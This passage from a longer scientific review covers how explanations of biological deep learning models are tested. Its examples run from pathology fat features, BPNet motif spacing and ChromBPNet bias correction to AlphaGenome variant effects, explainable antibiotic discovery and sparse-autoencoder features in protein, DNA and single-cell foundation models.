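Five people, two of them pathologists, then tried to recognise the feature in 200 patches. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others 90.0% to 95.5%. People could therefore reliably see what the name described, at least in single patches. Wulczyn and colleagues had not yet shown that a pathologist could score a patient's slides in a way that predicts survival, and all their cases came from one institution.

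#### Later evidence on tumours and fat

L'Imperio and colleagues examined that question in a 2023 validation study with pathologists. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) reports that pathologists could learn to recognize and score the feature, and that it predicted outcomes. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, notes that patients with widespread areas of the feature had a higher risk than those with only a small area.

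In the year that Wulczyn and colleagues published their results, another group of pathologists described nearly the same feature without using a model. They called it SARIFA (stroma areactive invasion front areas), meaning places where cancer cells touch fat cells directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that a bowel or stomach tumour counts as positive if at least five cancer cells are in direct contact with fat, and calls the two features "very similar but not identical". The SARIFA group had no heat map or patch clusters to interpret, so a biased reading of the network cannot explain why both groups singled out fat.

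*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) used deep learning to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The most predictive group of patches contained inflammatory cells and fat with occasional cancer cells. Brockmoeller and colleagues had already linked inflamed fat to lymph node spread in less deeply invasive tumours. The overlap is encouraging but only partial, since this pattern contains fewer cancer cells than the tumour adipose feature and more inflammation than SARIFA allows.

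In the 2026 meta-analysis, direct contact between tumour and fat predicted a worse outcome in colorectal cancer. All of the pooled studies were retrospective, using stored slides from patients whose outcomes had already occurred, and they differed in which patients they included and which other risk factors they adjusted for. The association is much better established than the one between islets and fat in diabetes, but its cause is still unknown. Fat cells might feed the tumour, or an aggressive tumour might be more likely to reach fat without provoking the scar tissue that usually separates them.

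## Laboratory tests of explanations in gene regulation and drug discovery

In gene regulation and drug discovery, researchers can test an explanation by altering the feature it highlights. Molecular biologists can change two letters of a cell's DNA without changing the rest, and chemists can buy or make a molecule that has so far only been scored by a model. By contrast, no one can move the fat in a patient's pancreas away from the islets to see whether insulin secretion recovers.

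Much of this work is about how cells switch genes on and off. Nerve cells and liver cells have nearly the same DNA but use different genes, largely because of proteins called transcription factors, which attach to DNA and raise or lower gene activity. Each transcription factor binds to a short pattern of DNA letters, called its motif. Several motifs often lie close together in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity, sometimes from many thousands of letters away. Transcription factors occupy only a small fraction of the motifs they could bind, so biologists want to know what else in the sequence matters, including how motifs are arranged.

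### From binding data to a spacing rule

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. They used ChIP-nexus, an experiment that pulls out the DNA attached to one of these proteins. An enzyme then digests each strand from its end until the protein blocks it, and sequencing shows where the enzyme stopped. The stopping points form a footprint that locates the protein almost to the exact base. They found 147,974 regions, each 1,000 bases long, where at least one of the four proteins bound.

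They trained a network called BPNet to predict the footprints from the DNA sequence alone. For each protein and each strand, it predicts the total number of stopping points in a region and how those points are distributed along it. On chromosomes kept out of training, the predicted distributions matched the data about as well as repeat experiments matched each other. The predicted totals were less accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured totals was 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments. The team suspects the total also depends on things outside the 1,000 letters, such as how tightly the surrounding DNA is packed.

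They then went from the network to a list of motifs in three steps:

1. DeepLIFT gave every letter in every region a score for its contribution to the predicted footprint of each protein.
2. A program called TF-MoDISco cut out short stretches with high scores, aligned them, and grouped similar ones. Averaging the scores within a group gave a motif that records how much each letter matters to the prediction at each position.
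3. The team scanned all the regions for places that both resembled one of these motifs and had high scores. This gave 241,005 motif locations.

Older programs find motifs by looking for letter patterns that occur more often than expected. They can go wrong in DNA that ancient viruses copied throughout the genome, because every letter of a copied sequence is over-represented. Of the 51 patterns TF-MoDISco found, 18 were unusually long, at more than 40 letters, and most of these came from such repeats. Counting letters made the whole copy look like one long motif, but the averaged attribution scores picked out the short parts that the network used to predict binding.

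To learn how motifs affect one another, the team queried the model directly. They inserted motif A into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted footprint, *h*(A). They then added motif B at a distance *d* and recorded the new height of the footprint at A. The ratio

*h*(A with B at distance *d*) / *h*(A)

is above 1 if B helps the protein bind at A. They also did the reverse in real sequences, replacing one motif of a natural pair with random letters.

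In both versions, a Sox2 motif increased predicted Nanog binding, especially within 35 DNA letters, but a Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif also increased predicted binding of the other proteins from as far as 150 letters away, roughly the length of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, one of the protein spools that package DNA.

The oddest result was that Nanog's predicted binding rose and fell with the distance to a neighbouring motif, peaking about every 10.5 letters. DNA is a helix that makes one full turn in about that length, so motifs at the preferred distances lie on the same side of the molecule. Avsec and colleagues offer two how-possibly explanations. Nanog might touch a neighbouring protein, which is easier if both are on the same side, or it might bind DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, where only one side is exposed.

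No one had programmed this rule into the network. The measurements also showed the pattern, with a higher average ChIP-nexus signal for Nanog where two motifs had the preferred spacing. *MEPP* (2022) later found a period of about 10 letters in the positions of Sox2 motifs around bound Nanog motifs, using a different kind of binding data and a statistical method that doesn't involve BPNet. The spacing preference is therefore very unlikely to be a quirk of one network or one explanation method.

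### Editing the motifs

Avsec and colleagues then chose one region on mouse chromosome 10 that contains a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif. Using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they changed two letters of the Sox2 motif in some cells (TTG became AGG) and two letters of the Nanog motif in others (TGA became GGC). They grew three independent lines of cells for each edit and repeated the binding experiments:

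| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Footprint lost | Almost gone near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Footprint lost, weaker binding nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. The one-way dependence is a more demanding test than the loss of a footprint after its own motif is damaged, which is unsurprising. If the two motifs merely tended to occur in the same kind of DNA, damaging the Sox2 motif should not have affected Nanog binding at the intact Nanog motif.

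The edits did not test the spacing rule directly, because replacing letters leaves the distances between motifs unchanged. The weaker Nanog binding around the damaged Nanog motif fits the rule, but also fits simple cooperation between nearby sites. The experiment covered only one region and measured binding, not gene activity.

An existing dataset allowed a broader test. Other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from the cells and measured which DNA became less accessible, and BPNet had not been trained on these data. The motif locations with the highest contribution scores overlapped more of the affected regions than locations chosen by two standard motif-finding programs. This supports the map across many regions, but only for motifs that Oct4 or Sox2 recognises.

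### Attributions that describe an enzyme

Binding experiments need a separate run for each protein, so laboratories more often measure which DNA is open, meaning packed loosely enough for proteins to reach. ATAC-seq uses the enzyme Tn5 to insert small tags into open DNA, while DNase-seq uses the enzyme DNase-I to cut it. Both enzymes act more readily on some DNA sequences than others, and a network trained on the results will learn these biases along with the real biological patterns.

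Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, trained an enlarged BPNet on ATAC-seq data. The attributions for the total signal in a region highlighted the motifs of known transcription factors, but those for the distribution of the signal within the region contained many patterns that matched no transcription factor. The most prominent closely resembled the sequence preferred by Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq. A biologist who did not know about Tn5 could have reported this pattern as a new motif. Testing on held-out chromosomes would not have revealed the mistake, because Tn5 had tagged those too.

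ChromBPNet deals with this by modeling the enzyme's effect with a separate network. The team first trains a small network on background DNA that is mostly closed, where nearly all the remaining pattern comes from the enzyme. They check its attributions to make sure it has not learned any transcription factor motifs, then freeze its weights. Next they train a larger network on open regions, with the two outputs combined, so the larger one only has to learn the patterns that the enzyme's effect does not account for. Finally, they disconnect the small network and explain the large one's predictions.

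*DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* (2026) describes how the program combines the two networks' outputs. The program adds the two predicted totals. To predict the distribution, it adds the networks' raw scores at each position and then converts the sums into probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the enzyme's preference by the openness of the DNA.

Suppose Tn5 tags position 1 four times as readily as position 2, but an experiment finds equal numbers of tags at both. For the product to match these counts, the large network has to predict that position 1 is only a quarter as open as position 2. That difference could be the footprint of a protein bound at position 1, which Tn5's preference had hidden in the raw data.

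Pampari and colleagues checked the correction using GM12878, a line of human immune cells that lacks GATA transcription factors. A GATA1 motif should therefore leave no footprint in these cells. The uncorrected model predicted a footprint identical to the one from the enzyme network, but this footprint disappeared after correction.

They also compared models trained separately on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data from the same cell type. The two assays use different enzymes to measure the same biology, so correct explanations should agree. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between the two assays' signals fell from 0.81 in the raw measurements to 0.58 in the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 in the corrected ones. Correction also reduced the distance between their attributions from 0.15 to 0.10. Adding the enzyme network barely changed predictive performance on the original, uncorrected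 data, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the model with the better explanations.

The method works because researchers already suspected that the enzymes distorted the data and had DNA on which to study the enzymes' effect alone. A distortion that affects open and closed DNA differently, or that both assays share, could remain. The correction also depends on the choice of background DNA. It was incomplete when the team trained the enzyme network on purified DNA, which lacks the proteins that package DNA in a cell.

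Corrected models have since produced long lists of candidate rules. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) tested 138 pairs of motifs in ChromBPNet models of developing human tissue and found that 67 had a stronger joint effect than the two motifs would have separately. One was a pair of motifs for the protein p53, and the spacing and orientation that the model predicted to be best matched the known arrangement. Recovering a known case is a good sign for the others, but each test altered only the model's input, so the less familiar pairs are still hypotheses to test in cells.

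### Surrogates that allow for saturation

DNA models are also hard to explain with surrogate methods such as LIME, because binding saturates. Once one mutation has destroyed a binding site, a second mutation there has little further effect.

A network might predict a signal of 10 for an intact site, 2 for the site with either of two mutations, and 1.1 for the site with both. A linear surrogate that subtracts 8 for each mutation would predict −6 for the double mutant. If the program instead fits the surrogate to all four sequences, the surrogate subtracts about 4.4 per mutation, well short of the predicted drop of 8 when either mutation is made to an intact site.

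Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced a method called SQUID that adds a curve. It works as follows:

1. Make 100,000 copies of a sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%, and run the network on all of them.
2. Fit a surrogate in which the letters' effects add up to a hidden quantity φ, and a curve *g* converts φ into the predicted signal. A further part of the surrogate describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around the curve.
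3. Read the letters' effects on φ as the explanation.

In the example, φ could be the number of harmful mutations, with *g*(φ) = 1 + 9^(1 − φ). This gives 10, 2 and about 1.1 for zero, one and two mutations. Each mutation adds the same amount to φ, and the curve *g* accounts for the saturation.

Seitz and colleagues found strong curves of this kind across the sequences they tested. For one sequence with a site for the transcription factor AP-1, the curved surrogate explained 86% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 58% for a linear one. SQUID can also include a term for every pair of letters, which separates a general ceiling on the signal from a specific interaction between two positions, two effects that a list of single scores mixes up.

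The team compared SQUID with other methods by measuring how much each method's attributions varied across 50 places in the genome with the same binding site. SQUID's attributions varied less than those from in-silico mutagenesis, saliency maps and LIME, and it generally did better in tests on other proteins and two other networks, including BPNet. Consistency is an imperfect standard because neighbouring proteins can change how a site works, and a method that smoothed away real differences would score well. More persuasively, SQUID also improved predictions of what single-letter variants do.

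Averaged over 50 locations, in-silico mutagenesis, DeepLIFT and SQUID all again showed BPNet's Nanog pattern, in which the Nanog motif has periodic stretches of A and T on either side. Seitz and colleagues think this probably reflects how DNA wraps around nucleosomes, the second of the two mechanisms that Avsec and colleagues had proposed. The three methods give the same result for what the network responds to, but why Nanog behaves this way is still an open question.

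### Right about genes, wrong about people

Larger networks predict a gene's activity from the DNA around it. Researchers usually train them on the reference genome, a single standard sequence, so the networks learn to predict differences in activity between genes. Doctors and medical researchers more often need to know why the same gene is more active in one person than in another.

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023) tested four leading networks, Enformer, Basenji2, ExPecto and Xpresso, on the genomes and measured gene activity of 421 people. The networks explained little of the variation in gene activity between people. For the limited set of genes where their predictions did change with a person's variants, they often got the direction wrong, predicting higher activity in people who had less. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023),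 in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, found the same problem with direction in a separate group of 839 people.

Predicting how activity differs between genes is much easier than predicting how it differs between people. Suppose half of all genes are off, with an average activity of 0 on a logarithmic scale, and half are on, with an average of 4, and that the standard deviation within each half is 1. A model that only distinguished genes that are on from genes that are off would reach a correlation of √(4/5), or about 0.89, across genes, while making the same prediction for every person. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, conclude that much of the apparently high performance of real models comes from separating these two groups of genes. They also found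 inconsistencies between published code and reported performance.

Getting the direction of an effect wrong is especially damaging to an explanation. A protein might restrain very active genes, so that its motif occurs mostly near them. The motif would then correlate with high activity across genes, and a network could learn that it raises activity. A faithful mutagenesis map would reproduce this error, presenting the motif as raising activity when it actually lowers it. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, but here researchers can test the motif's effect by damaging it in a cell.

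AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind network, is a stronger model of this type. It takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, including gene activity, openness and the binding of proteins. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, report that it matched or beat the best outside models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. Several of these tests compared predictions with variants that population studies had linked to a change in some measurement. The correlations were:

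| Effect of the variant on | Size and direction | Size only |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Openness of DNA | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Binding of the protein SPI1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The scores in the first column are higher partly because they give credit for predicting the direction correctly. A model that predicted every direction correctly but picked sizes at random could score 0.75 there and 0 in the second column (if true and predicted sizes are both spread evenly between zero and some maximum). AlphaGenome has therefore learned a good deal about direction, but it is poor at telling large effects from small ones for gene activity and SPI1 binding. Users can also get more reliable predictions of direction by leaving variants with weaker predictions undecided. The team set cut-offs at which 80% or 90% of the predicted directions for gene activity were right.

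These tests are easier than the one the earlier networks failed. They examine one variant at a time, chosen because it probably has an effect, whereas a person's genome combines many variants around each gene. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (June 2026) still describes networks trained on a single reference genome as struggling with the harder task, and in September Zhang and colleagues called it "far from solved" for disease.

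The obvious remedy is to train on many people's genomes. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, point out that the reference genome gives a network only one version of each location. Their model, Variformer, continues training an existing network on personal genomes paired with gene activity. This may improve predictions, but it brings back an old difficulty for explanations. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a network can predict equally well from a harmless variant as from the nearby one that affects gene activity.

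### Testing mutagenesis maps

AlphaGenome's most detailed worked case is *TAL1*, a gene that some leukaemias switch on. In certain patients, a mutation 7,500 DNA letters from the gene replaces one letter with three. AlphaGenome predicted that this raises *TAL1* activity, and mutagenesis maps of the sequence before and after the mutation suggested that the new letters complete a motif for the protein Myb. Laboratory work had already established this mechanism, which makes the case a useful positive control, but the team knew the answer when they chose it.

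A less selective test is to mutate every part of a sequence, including the parts marked as unimportant on a map. Researchers have done this for seven human enhancers that are active in the developing brain, heart, limbs and face. They altered the enhancers in blocks of 12 letters, put more than 260 altered versions into mice, and examined over 1,700 animals. Changing a block reduced or abolished the enhancer's activity in 60% of cases and increased or extended it in 9%.

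The motifs that machine-learning models had marked as important coincided with a change in activity 88% of the time, compared with 69% for blocks of DNA chosen at random. The models found only 59% of the blocks that affected activity. A marked motif is therefore a good candidate for an experiment, but the unmarked DNA between motifs may also affect activity.

Testing thousands of variants in mice is too slow and expensive, so laboratories use massively parallel reporter assays. They attach each version of a sequence to a marker gene, put the constructs into cells, and measure how much RNA each one produces. Because experimenters choose which letter differs, they can separately test variants that people inherit together. However, the sequence is usually cut off from its normal surroundings.

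The way researchers score variants also affects what the comparison can show. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026), for instance, computed its own models' variant scores as the absolute difference in predicted activity between the two versions of a sequence. This score can identify variants that have an effect, but it cannot show whether a model correctly predicts the direction of that effect.

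### Substructures in the search for an antibiotic

In drug discovery, the model's input is a molecule and the explanation is a piece of that molecule. Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, tested 39,312 compounds for toxicity to human cells and for their ability to stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. They trained graph neural networks on the results. Such a network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, repeatedly updates the numbers describing each part using those of its neighbours, and pools them into a score. They then scored 12,076,365 further compounds and looked for those with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity.

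A search program explains a high score by trimming bonds and rings from the edges of the molecule. After each cut, the network scores what remains. There are too many possible sequences of cuts to try them all, so the program concentrates on those that have produced high scores so far, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. It returns a small piece of the molecule that still scores highly by itself, which the team called a rationale. Compounds that share a rationale form a candidate class of antibiotics.

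Wong and colleagues bought and tested 283 compounds, about one for every 43,000 they had scored. Active compounds were over-represented in the classes defined by rationales. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and the bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, treatment cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold.

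The mouse results show that the compounds work in mice, but not that the rationale explains why. The search showed only that the fragment was enough to get a high score from the network, and it may have involved scoring fragments unlike any complete molecule in the training data. The enrichment among active compounds is better evidence because it comes from tests on bacteria, but members of a chemical class have more in common than one fragment. The fragment might cause the activity, or it might only identify a family whose members dissolve in membranes or enter cells unusually well.

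The rationale also did not show how the drug kills bacteria. According to Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, the team has strong evidence that the compounds dissipate the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to produce energy. This evidence came from work on bacteria. Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that the same laboratory found in 2020, appears to act similarly but belongs to a different structural class, so the fragment is evidently not necessary for this effect.

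The rationales were useful for guiding the search because they reduced a long list of scores to a few groups that a chemist could inspect and compare with known antibiotics. To test whether a rationale explains a compound's activity, a chemist would make close relatives of the compound. Some would keep the fragment identified by the rationale and change everything around it, and others would change a single atom within the fragment. If the first set stayed active, the second lost activity, and all the relatives reached the membrane equally well, the evidence that the fragment causes the activity would be much stronger.

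### Why change the biology at all?

More prediction tests could not replace an experiment, because held-out chromosomes share the associations in the training data, as held-out X-rays do. A prediction test checks a model's estimate of E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], the average outcome where the sequence *x* occurs naturally. If Sox2 motifs usually lie in open DNA, a network that confuses the motif's effect with that of its surroundings will pass the test.

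An edit lets researchers estimate E[*Y* | do(*X*₁ = *x*₁)], the average outcome when someone sets one part of the sequence and leaves the rest unchanged. The edited and unedited cells had the same DNA around the Sox2 motif, grew in the same conditions, and went through the same assay. Nanog binding fell in all three edited lines, and the two edited letters were the only systematic difference that could account for it. This result doesn't depend on whether BPNet is right about other regions of the genome.

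If editing a motif does not reduce binding, the result is harder to interpret, because the attribution map may be wrong or a second copy of the motif may be maintaining binding. Even when binding falls, the result can support several explanations, because any method that highlighted the motif would have predicted the loss. Edits are therefore most informative when rival explanations predict different results.

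Nanog's spacing rule could be tested this way. Inserting 5 letters between two motifs would turn one of them about 171 degrees, to the opposite side of the helix, while inserting 10 would turn it nearly full circle. If the side of the helix matters, binding should fall with 5 extra letters and largely recover with 10. If only distance matters, 10 letters should reduce binding at least as much as 5. The recovery would be expected whether the rule comes from contact between proteins or from DNA wrapping around nucleosomes. To distinguish between these explanations, a laboratory would have to alter the protein instead of the DNA, for example by giving cells a form of Nanog that can still bind its motif but cannot attach to Sox2.

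## Reading hypotheses from the internal features of biological foundation models

Attribution maps and motif edits trace a prediction back to the parts of the input that influenced it. A newer approach examines the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Researchers hope to find which properties of a protein or genome the network has learned to represent, including some that no biologist has described.

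Researchers who read hypotheses from internal features mostly study foundation models trained on unlabelled data. ESM-2, a protein language model, learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Geneformer and scGPT learned from the gene activity of about 30 million single cells each, and pathology models such as UNI learned from images of tissue.

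These models are trained without labels for binding sites. But evolution tends to preserve the amino acids in binding sites, so a model that represents such sites can predict hidden amino acids better.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a protein language model represents each amino acid as a list of numbers called activations. A small version of ESM-2 uses 320 numbers, one for each neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the image-network neuron that responds to both cats' heads and car bodies. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a particular combination of neurons, called a direction, for each concept.

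For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with these directions:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts change the first neuron, so its value alone does not identify any of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the directions from the activations. It works as follows:

1. Run the foundation model on many sequences and record the activations *x* at one layer.
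2. Encode each *x* as a much longer list of feature values, *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are learned weights.
3. Decode the list into a reconstruction of the activations, *x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *b* is a learned constant.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the activations are (1, 0). Feature values of 1, 0 and 0 reconstruct them exactly, but so do values of 2, 1 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single concept. The directions must have a fixed length, or training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

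Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, kept 32 of 4,608 features at each layer of Geneformer. Those features explained 77% to 85% of the variance in the activations, so they left out part of what the model computes.

Researchers can check whether the missing part matters by feeding the reconstruction back into the model. *RumiFold* (2026) did this for a model that describes protein functions. On 300 proteins, the accuracy of its descriptions fell only from 0.781 to 0.774, where 1 is perfect.

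### Giving the features names

An autoencoder returns thousands of numbered features without names. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained autoencoders on ESM-2's activations for 5 million proteins, expanding the 320 neurons at each of ESM-2's six layers into 10,240 features. It then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated with binding sites, domains and other properties.

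They scored each match with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision was the share of the amino acids activating a feature that had the annotation. Recall was the share of annotated regions in which the feature was active at least once. Counting recall by region can raise F1 substantially. For example, one feature responds to just two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in every such domain in the test set and nowhere else, so its F1 is 1. If recall had been counted by amino acid, it would have been 0.011 and the F1 about 0.02. Counting by region is reasonable, but it allows a label to be much broader than what the feature responds to.

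Simon and Zou counted a match if the F1 exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Much of that gap arises because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. These maximums represent about 25% of a layer's features and 14% of its neurons. The range of concepts matched is a better comparison, and features also led there, with up to 143 concepts against 15 for neurons.

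Most features matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, so Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe a sample of 1,200 features. Claude wrote each description from examples of proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, along with database information about them. It then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between its predictions and the real values was 0.72. This shows that the descriptions usually pick out the right kind of protein. It is weaker evidence that they correctly identify what in the protein activates the feature, because Claude predicted only one value per protein.

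A language model can describe any feature, whether or not the feature means anything, so labelling every feature does not show which labels are right. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of a newer protein model, including 2,984 as binding sites for small molecules and 1,189 as catalytic.

### Would an untrained network give the same features?

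The sanity check that exposed flaws in some saliency maps, replacing a network's weights with random numbers, also works for internal features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers tested whether the description helped that model recognise the words that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored similarly for trained and random networks.

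A random network can score well because it still converts each word into a consistent set of numbers. An autoencoder can recover a feature that responds to one particular word, which makes the feature very easy to describe. In the trained networks, features at later layers depended less on single words, but this did not raise the score.

Simon and Zou ran a similar control by shuffling ESM-2's weights. The shuffled model had hundreds of features that each responded to a single type of amino acid, but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. A feature labelled "zinc finger" is therefore evidence that a model has learned some biology, but one labelled "glycine" is not. The control in *RumiFold* instead left the autoencoder's dictionary of features untrained, and 1.1% of features received a label, compared with 13.7% after training. This shows that training the autoencoder matters, but it doesn't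 test whether training the protein model does.

Another option is to measure how features affect one another. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the dependencies between features before and after a processing step were always sparser in trained language models than in ones with random weights.

### Do the features recur?

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of a language model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model really uses.

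The features that don't recur may matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually. But groups of unstable features can still describe something real. Two autoencoders may divide the same small region of activation space along different directions, just as two mapmakers could describe the same flat field using north and east axes or north-east and north-west ones.

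These experiments used language models, and the rates may differ for models of proteins or DNA. Training several autoencoders costs much less than a laboratory experiment, so a biologist can reasonably require a feature to recur across them before testing it.

### Does changing a feature change the prediction?

A feature might match an annotation without affecting the model's output. Researchers can check by raising the feature's value inside the network (called steering) or setting it to zero.

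Simon and Zou steered three features that respond to glycine at every third position, a pattern typical of collagen. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine at position 2 and a hidden amino acid at position 5, and increased the features' activation at position 2 only. This raised the model's predicted probability of glycine at both positions. Steering features that respond to glycine in general affected only position 2. The labels correctly predicted what each group of features would do, although this pattern is much simpler than a binding site.

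Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time and compared how much the output changed for genes that matched the feature's label and for other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and the ratio was at least 2 for 30 of the 50 features. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the labels did not predict which genes would be most affected. However, the scGPT experiment gave every gene the same activity level instead of its measured one, which probably weakened the result.

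Passing all these checks would show that a feature is a stable, learned part of the model and that its label describes its effect on the output, but none of the checks involves new measurements of a protein or a cell.

### From a label to a hypothesis

A feature that matches a database entry shows that the model has learned something biologists already knew. To find something new, researchers look for features that conflict with the database or match no entry in it.

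One ESM-2 feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif in some enzymes. Among the proteins that strongly activated it, only one lacked the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found the motif listed for that protein in another database, InterPro, so the feature revealed a gap in Swiss-Prot but no new knowledge. They also used a feature to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, where Swiss-Prot lists none. This hypothesis would need testing, for instance by mutating the proposed sites and measuring whether the enzyme still binds its sugar.

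Simon and Zou suggest that apparent false positives often indicate missing annotations, but they illustrate this with selected examples. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) estimate this more systematically for DNA. They used genome models to search 80 bacterial genomes for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. At least two models flagged each of 305 regions missing from the reference annotations. The team reviewed them all by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, contained other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral.

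The same team tested f/19746, a feature in Evo 2 that Brixi and colleagues had found by searching for features more active in DNA with a known property than in other DNA. The feature was active in annotated prophages and in CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store after an infection. It stayed active when the team scrambled the spacers' letters, and the team takes this as evidence that Evo 2 had not merely memorised viral sequences. A scrambled spacer is no longer viral, so the feature must be responding to the DNA around it, which makes "viral DNA" an inexact label.

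Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature f/19746 on their 80 genomes, which contain 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, an existing prophage-detection tool. The feature therefore carries information about prophages beyond the examples in the original paper, but a biologist searching for prophages would do better with geNomad.

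Other groups have used features to propose new biology. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features may point to unknown mechanisms if they help predict a protein's properties but match no known function. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* names amino acids that might make nanobodies (small antibody fragments) more resistant to heat. A laboratory could test this by replacing each one and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds. Gujral, who worked on an early study of protein features, was more cautious, telling MIT News in 2025 that people could learn new biology by opening up the models once they become "a lot more powerful".

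### A null result in single cells

Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's features with the results of an experiment on cells. Of these features, 52% matched at least one database entry, and the matches covered processes such as cell division and DNA repair. Kendiukhov then asked whether the features also reflected which transcription factors control which genes.

The test used published data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one gene at a time. Kendiukhov ran data from cells with and without each change through Geneformer and recorded which features responded. Of 100 altered genes, 92 changed at least one feature. Kendiukhov also tested 48 transcription factors with known target genes, and the responding features were associated with those targets for only 3 of them (6%), compared with the study's goal of 30%. An autoencoder trained on a wider range of cells raised the number to 5, but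 most of these were different transcription factors.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together, but little about which genes control which. The test may understate what the model has learned, because it used only 20 cells per altered gene, an average of 2.5 features responded, and the list of known targets is incomplete. A second study by the same author, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), supports this conclusion. It switched off features and compared the effects with CRISPRi data. The direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

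A biologist who read only the feature labels could easily have missed this problem. Genes from one pathway can top a feature's list merely because their expression rises and falls together, yet such a list makes the feature look like a controller of that pathway.

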